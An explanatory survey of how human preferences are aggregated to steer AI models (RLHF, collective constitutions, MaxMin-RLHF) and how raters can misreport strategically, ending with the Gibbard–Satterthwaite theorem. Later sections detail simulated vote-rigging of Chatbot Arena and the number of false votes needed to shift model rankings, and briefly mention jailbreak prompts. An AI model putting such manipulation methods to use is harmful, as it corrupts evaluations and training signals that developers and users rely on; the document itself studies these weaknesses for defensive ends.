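# Strategic voting over AI values, and randomised voting rules meant to deter it

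## How people's values are combined to steer an AI, and what strategic voting is

Strategic voting means reporting preferences other than one's own to get a result one likes better. For example, a voter whose favourite candidate has no chance might vote for their second favourite instead. This can also happen when a company asks many people how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should behave and builds one system from their answers. The people disagree, and some may get a system they like better by exaggerating than by answering honestly.

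Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many individual preferences into one collective decision, dealt with strategic voting long before language models existed. One remedy it offers is a randomised voting rule, which gives each option a probability and then draws the winner according to those probabilities. Whether this is a sensible way to settle an AI's values depends on how it affects people's incentives and what drawbacks it has.

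### Where many judgements shape one system

Most of the combining happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) still calls the standard approach for frontier models. First, human annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which scores each possible answer, so that the scores predict the annotators' picks. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator picks answer $y$ over answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, so equal scores predict an even split and a wide gap predicts a lopsided one. Finally, the developer trains the language model's policy, the probability it gives each answer, to favour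 high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. That works tolerably when people mostly agree. When they hold different values, fitting a single score to all of them decides between those values, as a vote would, even if nobody intended it to.

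Written principles are a more visible way to steer an AI. A developer can write a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and have an AI model judge answers against it. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) let the public do it. They recruited 1,002 American adults, told them that the result would be rules for training a chatbot, and had them vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements through Polis, an online deliberation platform. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant entries, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement's score was the product of the estimated agreement rates in the two groups.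 A statement with 90% agreement in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 100% in one group and 40% in the other scores 0.40. Statements that scored above roughly 0.72 went into the constitution, and the researchers trained a model on it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a process less like a ballot, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate answers to each of a set of prompts. Researchers, and separately a reasoning model, looked for places where the rankings departed from the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and drafted changes. OpenAI adopted some of these after internal review and deferred or rejected others. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) turns comparisons into principles more directly, by generating a constitution from people's choices between answers, the reasons they give and their stated values about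 AI.

AI companies, rather than the public, still write these documents. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is 84 pages long, and Microsoft followed with a code of conduct in September. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, and one of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not claim a mandate from the governed. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Frazier (2026) makes a bolder proposal in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, which is to have a randomly selected council of 100 citizens choose three constitutions and to reserve federal contracts for models that follow one of them. The council would also need a voting rule to choose the constitutions.

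How much risk to accept is a question of the same kind. One person would tolerate a small chance that a model helps with something dangerous if it also answers many more legitimate questions, and another would not. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list the stages of development at which collective input could enter. These range from deciding whether anyone should build a system for a given use at all, through labelling data, to choosing training objectives and target metrics, where designers trade accuracy, safety, fairness and cost against each other. A threshold of acceptable risk could be one of the target metrics. Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but do not study an actual vote, and they observe that a few people usually make such choices centrally.

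Votes can also be simulated, so participants don't have to be present when the vote takes place. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system that learns from a sample of raters how a person with given characteristics would rate any answer. For each new prompt, it would generate many candidate answers, simulate the ratings of a representative group of people, and return the answer that wins under some voting rule. Related methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues fit separate reward models to groups of annotators, or infer an individual user's preferences from a few choices. Simulation doesn't obviously weaken the incentive to misreport. It may even strengthen it, because a rater who knows that her ratings will be used to simulate later votes has more reason to think about what the model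 will learn from them.

### The basic terms

These cases differ a great deal in practice, but the same four terms describe them all. A *participant* is anyone whose report counts, such as an annotator or a voter on Polis. An *option* is one of the possible choices, such as an answer, a principle or a threshold. A *preference profile* lists each participant's preferences. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns the participants' reports into one collective decision.

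In the classic setting, described in the Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, every participant ranks the options and the rule selects a single winner. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a wider definition, in which the rule returns a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Selecting a single winner is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1. A simple example of a rule that uses a lottery is random dictatorship, which draws one participant at random and carries out that participant's first choice. Language models suit this wider definition rather well, since they already produce their answers by chance. Conitzer and colleagues remark that it might even be fairer to vary the answer to a controversial question than to give the same one every time.

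Describing what a participant wants from a lottery requires knowing how much they value each option, not just how they rank the options. The standard measure is *expected utility*, the sum of each option's value to the participant multiplied by its probability. Suppose an assistant can answer a delicate medical question in full, answer it with heavy cautions, or refuse. Ana values these at 1, 0.7 and 0. An even chance of a full answer or a refusal is worth 0.5 to her, so she prefers getting the cautious answer for certain. Ben ranks the options in the same order, but he values them at 1, 0.3 and 0, so he prefers the gamble.

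A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $f$ for the rule, $u_i$ for participant $i$'s true expected utility, $t_i$ for that participant's truthful report, $r_i$ for any other report, and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everybody else. The condition is

$$u_i\big(f(t_i, r_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i})\big)$$

for every participant, every true preference, every false report and every combination of reports from the others. The same $u_i$ stands on both sides, because a liar still has to live with the result according to what she really wants. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state this inequality for RLHF, with a person's whole set of comparisons as the report and the trained policy as the result. They also define a looser version, in which misreporting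 may pay but never by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$.

For a randomised rule, the definition of strategyproofness compares lotteries before the draw (*ex ante*). An honest participant may still be very unhappy with the outcome after the draw (*ex post*). Strategyproofness is also of little use on its own, since a rule that ignores all reports and always returns the same answer is strategyproof. Theorists therefore ask for it together with other properties. Wojtowicz and colleagues pair it with unanimity, which requires that when all participants have exactly the same preferences, the rule returns what they all like best.

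### A rating that pays to be false

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three people rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 10. One would honestly give it a 3, and the other two a 6. Suppose each rater wants the final score to be as close as possible to her honest rating. If the developer takes the average, honest reports produce (3 + 6 + 6)/3 = 5. But if the first rater suspects that the others like the answer, she can get a score closer to her 3 by reporting 0, which lowers the average to (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4.

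How far she should exaggerate depends on the others' ratings. These add up to 12, so she would have to report −3 to bring the average down to exactly 3. The lowest rating allowed is 0, so that is her best report. If the others had given 4 each, her best report would have been 1. When ratings are averaged, a strategic rater therefore has to guess what everyone else will report, which she wouldn't need to do under a strategyproof rule.

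The example can run one step further than Conitzer and colleagues take it. If the other two raters expect the 0, they can answer with 9 each, and the average becomes (0 + 9 + 9)/3 = 6. Nobody can then do better by changing their own rating, because the other two have exactly the score they want and the first rater can't go below 0. But the recorded ratings are now 0, 9 and 9, which make a mild disagreement look bitter and will mislead anyone who later uses them to learn how divided people are.

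With the median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, the trick fails. Honest reports of 3, 6 and 6 have a median of 6, and so do 0, 6 and 6. The first rater can't change the result, so she may as well tell the truth. This follows from a general result about medians, which Conitzer and colleagues trace to Hervé Moulin. The result assumes that raters only want the final score to be close to their own. The median also has a drawback. Averaging the honest ratings would give 5, which is closer to the first rater's 3 than the median of 6.

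### Strategy, error, noise and sabotage

A 0 in the data doesn't by itself show whether the rater was voting strategically, sincerely thought the answer was worthless, misread it, clicked carelessly, or wanted to wreck the system.

Honest error tends to lean in a particular direction. *Aggregation* gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire, so that decisions made late in the afternoon may reflect fatigue more than medical judgement. Fatigue presumably affects annotators at the end of a long session too, and habit or the framing of a question can also bias their answers. Random noise doesn't lean in any direction. The same person may answer the same close comparison differently the second time, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for. An attacker wants to make the system worse, rather than to get a result he thinks is good.

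Kleine Buening and colleagues count an annotator as misreporting only if she chooses to answer throughout as if she had different preferences. They define it this way to exclude corrections of random error. In their model, even an honest annotator's labels are partly random, so if she later flipped a label that had gone against her real view, she would be making her report more accurate.

These distinctions matter because a defence against one problem can be useless or harmful against another. More data helps with random noise, since stray clicks cancel out, but if a rater consistently misreports a preference over a thousand comparisons, more data only gives the developer a more precise estimate of the false preference. For tired or confused annotators, *Aggregation* suggests giving more weight to consistent ones, letting people discuss before they label, asking how confident they are, and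 modelling fatigue explicitly. Weighting by consistency could easily backfire with strategic raters, who are following a plan and may well look more consistent than honest ones. Conitzer and colleagues worry more generally that somebody could use a procedure for correcting people's answers towards their supposed "true" values to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

To defend against attackers, researchers typically assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and look for learning methods that still work. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this work, known as robust learning, from their own, which belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own ends. A crude robust method would discard the 0 that appears alongside two 6s, but it would also discard a sincere 0 from a member of a minority, and hearing from such people is much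 of the reason for asking a varied group.

Strategic misreporting, unlike fatigue or malice, depends on the aggregation rule. The rater whose honest score is 3 writes 0 only because the developer averages the scores, and under the median she would have no reason to. She means no harm, although, as Wojtowicz and colleagues stress, her distortion harms others. Changing the rule is therefore a more promising response to her than screening her out.

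The same change guarantees much less protection against an attacker. Under a strategyproof rule, people gain nothing by lying about what they want, but someone who wants the worst answer can report that truthfully and have it counted. Some strategyproof rules happen to limit the damage. If a vandal replaces the rater whose honest score was 3, the median stays at 6 whatever he writes, but two vandals out of three raters could move it wherever they liked.

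## How misreporting changes the result in current aggregation methods

When a developer averages ratings, it is easy to see how a rater could gain by lying, because she only has to overstate her view. Reward models, and several methods that researchers have proposed for combining people's values, allow lies that are harder to spot. A participant can often tell the truth about the options that have a real chance of winning and misreport something that seems irrelevant.

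### Reward models and the Borda count

The data that developers use to fit a reward model leave out who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that when one fitted score has to cover many people with different values, it ranks the answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking and picks the highest total. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a last 0.

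An option in first place beats three others, an option in second place beats two, and so on, so Borda points are really just pairwise wins. That is why the rule can turn up in a system where nobody ranks anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues define the Borda count of an answer $a$ as its average win rate,

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. Their theorem states that the reward model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $BC(a)>BC(b)$. To see why, note that fitting a Bradley–Terry model means adjusting the scores until the wins they predict for each answer match the wins in the data (apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit). An answer can only have more predicted wins than another if its score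 is higher, so ordering by score and ordering by wins come to the same thing.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real training data don't meet these conditions. For example, if some pairs are compared more often than others, an answer's score also depends on which answers it was compared with. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of RLHF, though probably a useful one. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on artificial data, its scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average of people's true utilities.

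Borda points record how many people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer users badly need the information. Because the answers that well-off users prefer win most of the comparisons, RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less, even though mentioning it would do more good overall.

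A poorer student can't fix this by stating her preference more forcefully, because each comparison only lets her pick one of two options. But she can misreport *other* comparisons. Suppose three voters rank answers A, B, C and D. Two rank them A, B, C, D and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Honest reports give A 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and B 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so A wins. If the third voter reports B, C, D, A instead, A drops to 6 points while B still has 7, so her favourite wins.

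| Reports | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The third voter puts A last | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| All three put their favourite's main rival last | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In RLHF, the third voter would be an annotator who labels six pairs and lies about two of them, A against C and A against D. She truthfully labels A against B, the only comparison she cares about, so an auditor who checked only that pair would find nothing wrong. The reward model scores B above A even though two-thirds of the labels on that pair favour A.

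The last row of the table shows what happens when the other two voters respond in kind. C, which everybody honestly ranks third, then ties for first place. (One of them would have been enough to restore A, but neither can be sure what the other will do.)

A single liar decides the outcome among three voters but changes almost nothing among thousands of annotators. Suppose a large pool of annotators splits in the same proportions as the three voters. A loses two points for each person who lies by putting it last, and its honest lead is a third of a point per person, so B wins once more than one-sixth of the pool, or half of B's supporters, lies. They wouldn't need to conspire, since each could find the same lie independently, but each would have to think her own labels might matter.

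Siththaranjan and colleagues did not observe anyone doing this. They take the incentive from voting theory, where it has long been known, and use their theorem to apply it to RLHF. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) take it as given that RLHF is an implicit Borda count, and list robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

As a first step, Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree or judged by different standards. The developer can then be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured how often the reward model preferred a harmful answer to a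 safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. The rate fell from 25.1% with a standard reward model to 13.4% with the most cautious version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Their experiment concerned jailbreaks rather than strategic raters, though, and the cautious version could well do worse than the standard one against such raters. If disagreement about an answer lowers its score, a small group that wants the answer to lose only has to create disagreement about it.

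### Averaged preference vectors

Another approach is to estimate each person's values separately and then average them. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, such as whether a car should hit a barrier and kill its young passengers or hit two elderly pedestrians. Each participant would be assigned a preference vector $\theta$, a list of weights on features of the outcome, fitted to their answers. If $x$ lists the features of one outcome and $y$ those of another, the person prefers $x$ when $\theta\cdot x>\theta\cdot y$. The car would follow the average of everybody's vectors.

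Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how this averaging affects a minority. In their model, the population has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same vector. The minority is a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the population. Only a vector's direction affects its ranking of outcomes, so they measure disagreement by the angle between the two groups' vectors. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all directions, groups at 90 degrees disagree on half of them, and groups at 180 degrees disagree on all of them.

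Averaging shortchanges the minority even if everyone is honest. Its share of the disputed cases is

$$\frac{\text{angle between the majority's vector and the average}}{\text{angle between the majority's vector and the minority's}}.$$

For a 30% minority at 90 degrees to the majority, this is 25.8%. At 150 degrees it is only about 12.5%. The more the groups disagree, the further this figure falls below the minority's share of the population.

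In the 90-degree case, the minority can exaggerate by reporting a vector about 115 degrees from the majority's, which pulls the average a little further and raises its share of disputes from 25.8% to 28.2%. But the majority can exaggerate too, and its report has more weight in the average. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can make the average equal to its own true vector by shifting its report away from the minority's by the right amount.

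Feffer and colleagues then look for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group makes one definite report and neither can do better by changing its own. In the example, the majority reports a vector about 25 degrees off its true one, on the side away from the minority, while the minority reports a vector at 90 degrees to the majority's true one. The two distortions cancel, so the average is exactly the majority's true vector. The minority wins no disputes, whereas it would have won about a quarter if everyone had reported honestly. They show that the average equals the majority's true vector in every such equilibrium.

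An equilibrium of this kind exists only if the angle between the groups is less than $180^\circ-\sin^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\big)$, which is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and about 125 degrees for a minority of 45%. At larger angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, whatever the two groups report. So averaging is least stable when the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, which is also when people would most want a voting rule to settle the matter.

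It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real people. The model lets participants state their vectors directly, whereas the Moral Machine inferred them from choices, so a real liar would have to answer a long series of dilemmas as if she were somebody else. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group needn't coordinate if each knows the sizes of the groups and which way the average vector points. Participants in an online survey know neither, but both would be much easier to guess if the model and polling were published.

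The alternatives that Feffer and colleagues discuss all have drawbacks. Taking the median weight on each feature separately prevents any individual from gaining by lying, but a group acting together still can. In the two-group model, the median voter always belongs to the majority, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying, and the share of disputes the minority can expect to win equals its share of the population. Feffer and colleagues also report the standard complaints that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. They doubt that any voting method is enough by itself, and want people with conflicting values to discuss their differences as well.

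### The worst-off labeler and the loudest one

MaxMin-RLHF, published in 2024, roughly gives priority to the worst-off person, which is one way to keep majorities from dominating. It estimates what each labeler (or group of labelers) values and looks for the policy that makes the lowest reward anyone receives as high as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a two-person example that a labeler can benefit by pretending to be worse off than she is.

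As in the Moral Machine, each labeler has a vector of weights and each answer has a vector of features. A labeler's reward for an answer is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. To make their example concrete, let the features be detail and caution. Labeler 1 cares only about detail, so her weights are $(1,0)$. Labeler 2 cares equally about both, with weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Answer $a$ has features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and answer $b$ has features $(\tfrac34,0)$. The reward for $a$ is $\tfrac12$ for both labelers, while the reward for $b$ is $\tfrac34$ for labeler 1 and $\tfrac38$ for labeler 2. The lowest reward is $\tfrac12$ under $a$ and $\tfrac38$ under $b$, so MaxMin-RLHF picks $a$.

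Now suppose labeler 1 reports weights of $(1,-1)$, as if she strongly disliked caution. Under this report, $a$ gives her a reward of 0 and $b$ still gives her $\tfrac34$. The lowest *reported* reward is now 0 under $a$ and $\tfrac38$ under $b$, so the method switches to $b$. Her true reward rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$, while labeler 2's falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac38$. A rule meant to protect the worst-off labeler has therefore made an honest labeler worse off and benefited one who misreported.

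This assumes that the method must choose one answer. Language models can randomise between answers, and if MaxMin-RLHF may do so too, the same lie makes it give $b$ with probability $\tfrac47$. Labeler 1's expected reward is then $\tfrac{9}{14}$, or about 0.64, which is less than 0.75 but more than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. Randomising a rule therefore does not by itself make it strategyproof.

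Pessimistic Social Welfare, also from 2024, instead adds up cautious estimates of each labeler's rewards and picks the policy with the highest total. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same two answers, but with a labeler 2 who cares only about caution, $(0,1)$. Honest reports give $a$ a total of 1 and $b$ a total of $\tfrac34$. If labeler 1 again reports $(1,-1)$, the total for $a$ falls to $\tfrac12$ and $b$ wins. Labeler 1 gains $\tfrac14$, and labeler 2's reward falls to zero.

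Their second, more alarming result about this method is that a single strategic labeler can reduce total welfare from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero. The labeler does this by exaggerating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about, including the labeler.

A numerical example illustrates the general proof. It has eleven labelers, three features, and a maximum length of 10 for each labeler's weight vector. Ten of the labelers have true weights $(1,0,0)$, and labeler 1 has true weights $(0,1,0)$. None of them cares about the third feature, which might be a slightly old-fashioned tone. Answer $a$ has features of about $(0.9999,0,0)$ and answer $b$ about $(0,0.01,0.99995)$. If everyone reports honestly, $a$ is worth about 10 in total and $b$ is worth 0.01, all of it to labeler 1. If she instead reports $(0,0,10)$, the reported value of $b$ becomes 9.9995, just above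 the 9.999 for $a$, so the method picks $b$. She gains 0.01, and the other ten together lose nearly 10.

In this worst case, the lie works because the other ten labelers have mild preferences, while the cap allows labeler 1 to claim one as strong as all of theirs together. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same length, her lie would count for 1 against 10 and fail. But rescaling would also erase honest differences in how much people care, and it wouldn't stop the lie in the two-person example, where $(1,-1)$ scaled to length 1 still gives $b$ a total of 0.53 against 0.5 for $a$.

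Labelers compare answers rather than stating weights, and under the Bradley–Terry model the method infers strong preferences from consistent choices. Each of the ten honest labelers would pick $a$ over $b$ about 73% of the time. Labeler 1, who barely has a preference, would pick $b$ about 50.2% of the time if she were honest. To tell the large lie, she would only have to pick $b$ almost every time, which would make her look like the most consistent labeler in the pool.

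Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these results for labelers who care about the final policy and provide enough data for the method to estimate their reported weights exactly. They also propose a method based on medians and show that strategyproofness requires giving up some welfare.

### What people have been seen to do

The results so far show that certain lies would benefit the people who tell them. Much of the evidence on whether people do tell them comes from public rankings of models rather than from training data. Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, as developers do with annotators' comparisons, and ranks the models by score. A high rank is good publicity, so anyone with a stake in a model has a reason to vote for answers they don't prefer.

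*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many false votes would change the ranking. The researchers added a simulated attacker to past voting data and assumed that it could recognise the target model's answers 95% of the time. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 false votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Lowering the fourth-placed model to fifth took only 163. Each model appears in a small fraction of the match-ups, so the attacker would have had to submit far more prompts than votes, about 45,000 to raise the second-placed model to first and 206,000 to raise the fifth-placed model to first.

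Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran a similar simulation on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. In one run, about 27,000 additional ordinary votes moved a mid-sized Microsoft model up one place, while rigged votes moved it up 15. They found that a more efficient attacker could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. That count includes every match-up the attacker takes part in, so it should be compared with the tens of thousands of prompts in the other simulation.

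Both teams told Chatbot Arena about the problem in 2024, before they published. The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and further checks. Neither team interfered with the live ranking. According to a note from the site in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate it as of January 2025. This is only weak evidence that rigging was rare, since careful rigging would look like ordinary voting. The simulations show how fragile such a ranking is without strong defences, but they don't measure how often anyone exploits the weakness. They also model one party casting many votes, which is closer to ballot stuffing than to an individual annotator slanting her own answers.

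Feedback from ordinary users lies closer to training. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study how a developer could use such clicks as preference data. Users know their own questions better than hired annotators do, but nobody checks their work. Cai and Li therefore have a stronger and a weaker model produce the two answers, and estimate each user's attentiveness from how often she picks the stronger one. If the population as a whole would prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $p$, they assume that user $j$ picks it with probability

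$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(p-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $\eta_j$ runs from 0, for somebody who clicks at random, to 1, for somebody who pays full attention. The developer then keeps only the clicks of attentive users.

This model accounts for careless users, but not for those who lie on purpose. A user who deliberately picked the worse answer would need a negative $\eta_j$, which the model doesn't allow. A subtler liar could pass as attentive by answering honestly about recipes and spreadsheets, which make up most of her clicks, and misreporting only on the one political topic where she wants to influence the AI.

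None of these works reports an ordinary RLHF annotator misreporting for strategic reasons. Siththaranjan and colleagues borrow the incentive to misreport from voting theory, Feffer and colleagues derive it from a game between two imaginary groups, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove it with constructed examples. There are reasons to expect little strategic misreporting in routine labelling. Annotators work for pay under written instructions, their employers may check their answers, each has only a tiny influence on the finished model, and they may not care how it turns out. The incentive should be much stronger when participants know they are deciding something they care about, as in a public vote on an AI's constitution, or when a few people have a lot of influence.

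Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, noted that AI systems built to follow society's combined values were still uncommon and mostly used for research. He also argues that theorists pay too much attention to tactical voting, which is only one way to manipulate the result. Someone who wants a different outcome can also change who counts as a member of society, ask loaded questions, or influence what people value. A designer who can do any of these has little need to falsify a ballot, and no voting rule, even a strategyproof one, would prevent them.

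Developers can test how much a method rewards lying before anyone exploits it. An and Du describe a measure from auction research called regret, which is the most a participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. To estimate it, researchers train a neural network to run the auction and search by computer for the most profitable lie in each sampled case. The same test would work on a reward model, at least in principle. However, a poor search misses profitable lies, and An and Du warn that auctions that looked safe in training have failed against a stronger search.

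## What deterministic rules can and cannot do about misreporting

A developer can change a method that rewards a particular lie. Replacing the average with the median, for example, removes the rater's incentive to write 0 instead of 3. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if people may hold any preferences at all, no deterministic rule worth using removes the incentive for every lie. Each deterministic defence must therefore assume something about what people want, what the AI system can do, or what participants can pay.

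### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) formally states the theorem, which applies to rules that let participants submit any ranking of the options and use those rankings, without chance, to pick exactly one winner. At least three options must be able to win, meaning that each is elected under some combination of reports. The only strategyproof rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one fixed participant always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

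Dropping any of the conditions changes the result. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the less preferred option can only help it win. If people's preferences follow a known pattern, the median can work, as it did for the three raters. If the rule may return several tied winners, the theorem doesn't apply directly, because a ranking of single options doesn't settle how someone compares sets of them. If the rule may use chance, random dictatorship is strategyproof, and no voter is the dictator in advance. Changing the ballot doesn't help, because Gibbard proved a more general version of the theorem that covers ratings and any other form of ballot.

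Economists have proved the theorem in many ways, and *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) adds one that uses topology. The sketch below uses three options, A, B and C, and is close to a proof that Philip Reny published in 2001.

A strategyproof rule must be monotonic, meaning that if it picks A, and one participant then submits a new ranking that still ranks A above every option it was above in her old one, A still wins. Suppose B won instead. If her old ranking put B above A, someone who really held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If it put A above B, so does the new ranking, and someone who really held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

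It implies that an option everyone ranks first must win, because some combination of reports elects that option, and moving it to the top of every ranking can't stop it from winning. It also implies that B can't win if everyone prefers C to B. If B did win, it would still win after C was moved to the top of every ranking, because C was already above B. But everyone would then rank C first, so C would have to win.

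Suppose everyone submits the ranking A C B, so that A wins. The participants then change their rankings to B A C, one at a time. By the end everyone ranks B first and B wins, so at some point one participant's change must make B the winner. We call her the pivotal participant. The table shows what happens as she and the others change their rankings further.

| Line | Participants before her | Pivotal participant | Participants after her | Winner |
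|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A C | A B C | A C B | A |
| 2 | B A C | B A C | A C B | B |
| 3 | B C A | B A C | C A B | B |
| 4 | B C A | A B C | C A B | A |
| 5 | C B A | A C B | C A B | A |
| 6 | C B A | A C B | C B A | A |

Lines 1 and 2 show the change that makes B win. In line 3, B still beats everything it beat in line 2, so it wins again. In line 4, the pivotal participant puts A back above B. C can't win, because by monotonicity it would also have won in line 3, and B can't win, because it would also have won in line 1, so A wins. In line 5, A still beats everything it beat in line 4, so it wins again. In line 6, the participants after the pivotal one move A to the bottom. B can't win, because everyone prefers C to it, and C can't win, because it would also have won in line 5, so A still wins.

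So A wins in line 6 even though everyone except the pivotal participant ranks it last. By monotonicity, A wins whenever she ranks it first, whatever the others report. By the same argument, B and C each have such a participant. All three must be the same person, because otherwise two different people could rank different options first, and both options would have to win. She is therefore a dictator. The argument is the same with more than three options, but placing the extra options takes more care.

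### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues measure how bad a dictatorship would be for RLHF, which the theorem doesn't do. Suppose ten labelers judge eleven answers. Each labeler has her own favourite, worth 1 to her and 0 to the other nine. The eleventh answer is a compromise that all ten value at 0.99. Choosing the compromise gives an average reward of 0.99, while a dictatorship chooses the dictator's favourite, for an average of 0.1. As the value of the compromise approaches 1, the dictatorship's share of the best possible welfare falls towards a tenth.

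Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a limit on every strategyproof RLHF method, however much data it has. With $k$ labelers, its worst-case loss in average reward (the "suboptimality") is at least $(k-1)/k$, and it can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Their proof turns the method into a voting rule. Each answer gets its own feature, so that labelers can hold any preferences, and each ranking becomes a set of rewards: 1 for the first choice, slightly less than 1 for the second, and almost nothing for the rest. If the method beat the bound, the voting rule couldn't be a dictatorship, because a dictatorship fails to beat it in examples like the one above. The rule also couldn't be confined to two answers, because everyone might value both of them at almost nothing. But it would still be strategyproof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out that combination.

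With 1,000 labelers, a dictatorship may achieve as little as a thousandth of the best possible welfare. It achieves the full amount if everyone agrees, but a developer who asks many different people for their views presumably doesn't expect that.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to rules that use chance, but the extension has a gap. They take Gibbard's work to show that a strategyproof rule with chance must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules confined to two options. But as *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* states Gibbard's 1977 theorem, the mixture can also include other rules that depend on one person's report. One such mixture draws a labeler at random and flips a coin between her first and second choices. She can't gain by lying, because naming her true top two gives her the best possible pair. In the example with ten labelers, this rule picks the compromise half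 the time, for an average reward of about 0.55 instead of 0.1.

The bound itself probably still holds, but showing this takes a harder example, in which each labeler has 100 private favourites and ranks the compromise 101st, while still valuing it at nearly 1. The coin-flipping rule then never picks the compromise. More generally, if a strategyproof rule consults one person and treats all answers alike, it can't give her 101st choice a higher probability than any of her first 100, so the compromise wins at most one time in 101. But examples like this need many more answers than labelers. With ten answers and 1,000 labelers, drawing an answer at random guarantees a tenth of the best possible welfare (as long as no reward is negative), which is far better than a thousandth.

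### Returning a whole ranking

A rule that returns a ranking of all the options might avoid these problems, because a ranking leaves more room for compromise than a single winner. Such a rule would be useful in RLHF, where Conitzer and colleagues propose having several people rank the candidate answers to each prompt, combining their rankings into one, and training the reward model on the result.

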